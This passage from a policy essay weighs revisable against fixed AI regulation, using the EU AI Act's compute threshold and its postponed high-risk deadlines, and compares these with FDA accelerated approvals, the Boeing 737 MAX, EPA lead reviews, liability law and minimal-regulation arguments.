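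Businesses also need to plan. A company that organises its training around a threshold of 10^25 operations wants to know whether the figure will soon be 10^24. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty part of the law, because "systemic risk" is a flexible category. Reuel and Undheim recommend regular review dates, published reasons and transition periods when companies can follow either the old or the new rules. These measures reduce surprises but slow adaptation. Predictable dates are probably worth some loss of speed, since a rule is of little use if it changes faster than companies can comply.

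The democratic objection is that officials or private experts end up changing rules that elected representatives passed. This matters more for mainly moral questions, such as whether an employer may use software to read workers' emotions, than for mainly technical ones, such as whether 10^25 operations still identifies the leading models. The AI Act broadly follows this distinction. The Commission can amend the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, subject to objections, but only the legislature can change the list of banned practices.

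Regulators may also lack the information they need to revise rules well. The EU commissioner responsible for technology has admitted to learning of some AI incidents from the press. But a fixed rule requires more foresight, because it has to be right the first time. Schuett and colleagues recommend giving regulators investigative powers and requiring developers to share information. Such requirements would be useful under almost any approach, including liability law, since injured people need evidence too.

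### When revision weakens the rules

A procedure for strengthening rules can usually weaken them as well, and critics of revisable rules can point to a recent example in the EU. According to the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

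Job applicants therefore have to wait 16 months longer for the rules. The delay may also have lasting effects, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their makers change them significantly.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to their completion. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates instead, putting predictability ahead of adaptability. They had a good reason, because companies help write the standards and would have had an incentive to work slowly if the start date depended on them.

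The postponement is weaker evidence against adaptive regulation than it appears. The EU made the change through an ordinary law, not the Act's built-in powers, and could have changed any statute the same way. The same law tightened the rules by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Mondaq describes it as a tidy-up that leaves the Act's structure intact. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and the legislature adopted it less than eight months later. Legislators can evidently move quickly when they want to, so slow lawmaking may be partly due to a lack of political will.

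One safeguard is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The AI Act does this for its list of high-risk uses. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses significant risks and its removal doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. The Act sets no such conditions for raising its compute threshold. The conditions on the list bind only the Commission, so they couldn't have stopped Parliament and the Council from postponing the rules.

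### Evidence from medicines, aviation and air pollution

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the manufacturer later tests whether patients benefit. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) examined 93 such approvals for cancer drugs and found that later trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them. Some of the other drugs may also help, since some trials were unfinished or did not measure survival.

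Removing a drug that fails is harder. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal. By then, Congress had strengthened the FDA's powers to require confirmatory trials and withdraw drugs faster. This record supports early approval with later correction only if the regulator can enforce the correction when a company contests it.

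Aviation regulators revise their rules after accidents, and commercial flying has become far safer over the decades, though better aircraft and training also contributed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this process can fail. Within ten days of the first crash in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new instructions for pilots. An internal analysis that December estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly criticised. But money was not the only problem, because the FAA had the data and the power to ground the aircraft months earlier.

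Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years. An environmental group in Missouri sued over the missed reviews, a court ordered the agency to complete one, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit by 90%. The review deadline worked once people outside the agency enforced it. Parliament or a member state could sue the European Commission for failing to update the compute threshold, but a citizen probably couldn't. The phrase "when necessary" would also give judges little basis for ruling that an update was overdue.

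### Bans, lawsuits and minimal regulation

Supporters of fixed prohibitions think some uses of AI are so dangerous or wrong that the rules against them should not be repeatedly renegotiated. A ban is easy to understand and gives companies no regular reviews at which to argue for a higher threshold. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted since 1995. A ban suits a specific, widely condemned use, such as generating child sexual abuse material. It is harder to apply to AGI, because people disagree about what the term means, and a ban based on training compute would need the same updates as the EU's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is itself not fixed, since it would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

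Others would rely on liability law, which lets injured people sue. Companies would then decide how to avoid causing harm, and they usually know their products better than a regulator does. Courts can also apply existing legal duties to new technology without waiting for a statute. The EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

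Liability works poorly when harm is hard to prove or too large to pay for. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was at fault. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so liability gives it a financial reason to guard against only about a tenth of the damage. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues for a wider range of mechanisms that measure and price AI risk, from self-governance to government mandates. Frequent harms, such as wrong advice to customers, are easier to price than a catastrophe that has never happened.

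People who favour minimal regulation object to acting before harm appears. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. Early rules can prevent useful inventions without anyone knowing what was lost, and established companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. Waiting for problems to arise may well be the best way to learn when harms are small and reversible, but it fails when people can't undo the harm, which was Collingridge's concern. Supporters of adaptive regulation could meet part of the objection by letting a rule lapse after five years unless regulators showed that it had prevented harm. That would be almost impossible to show for a rule against rare disasters.
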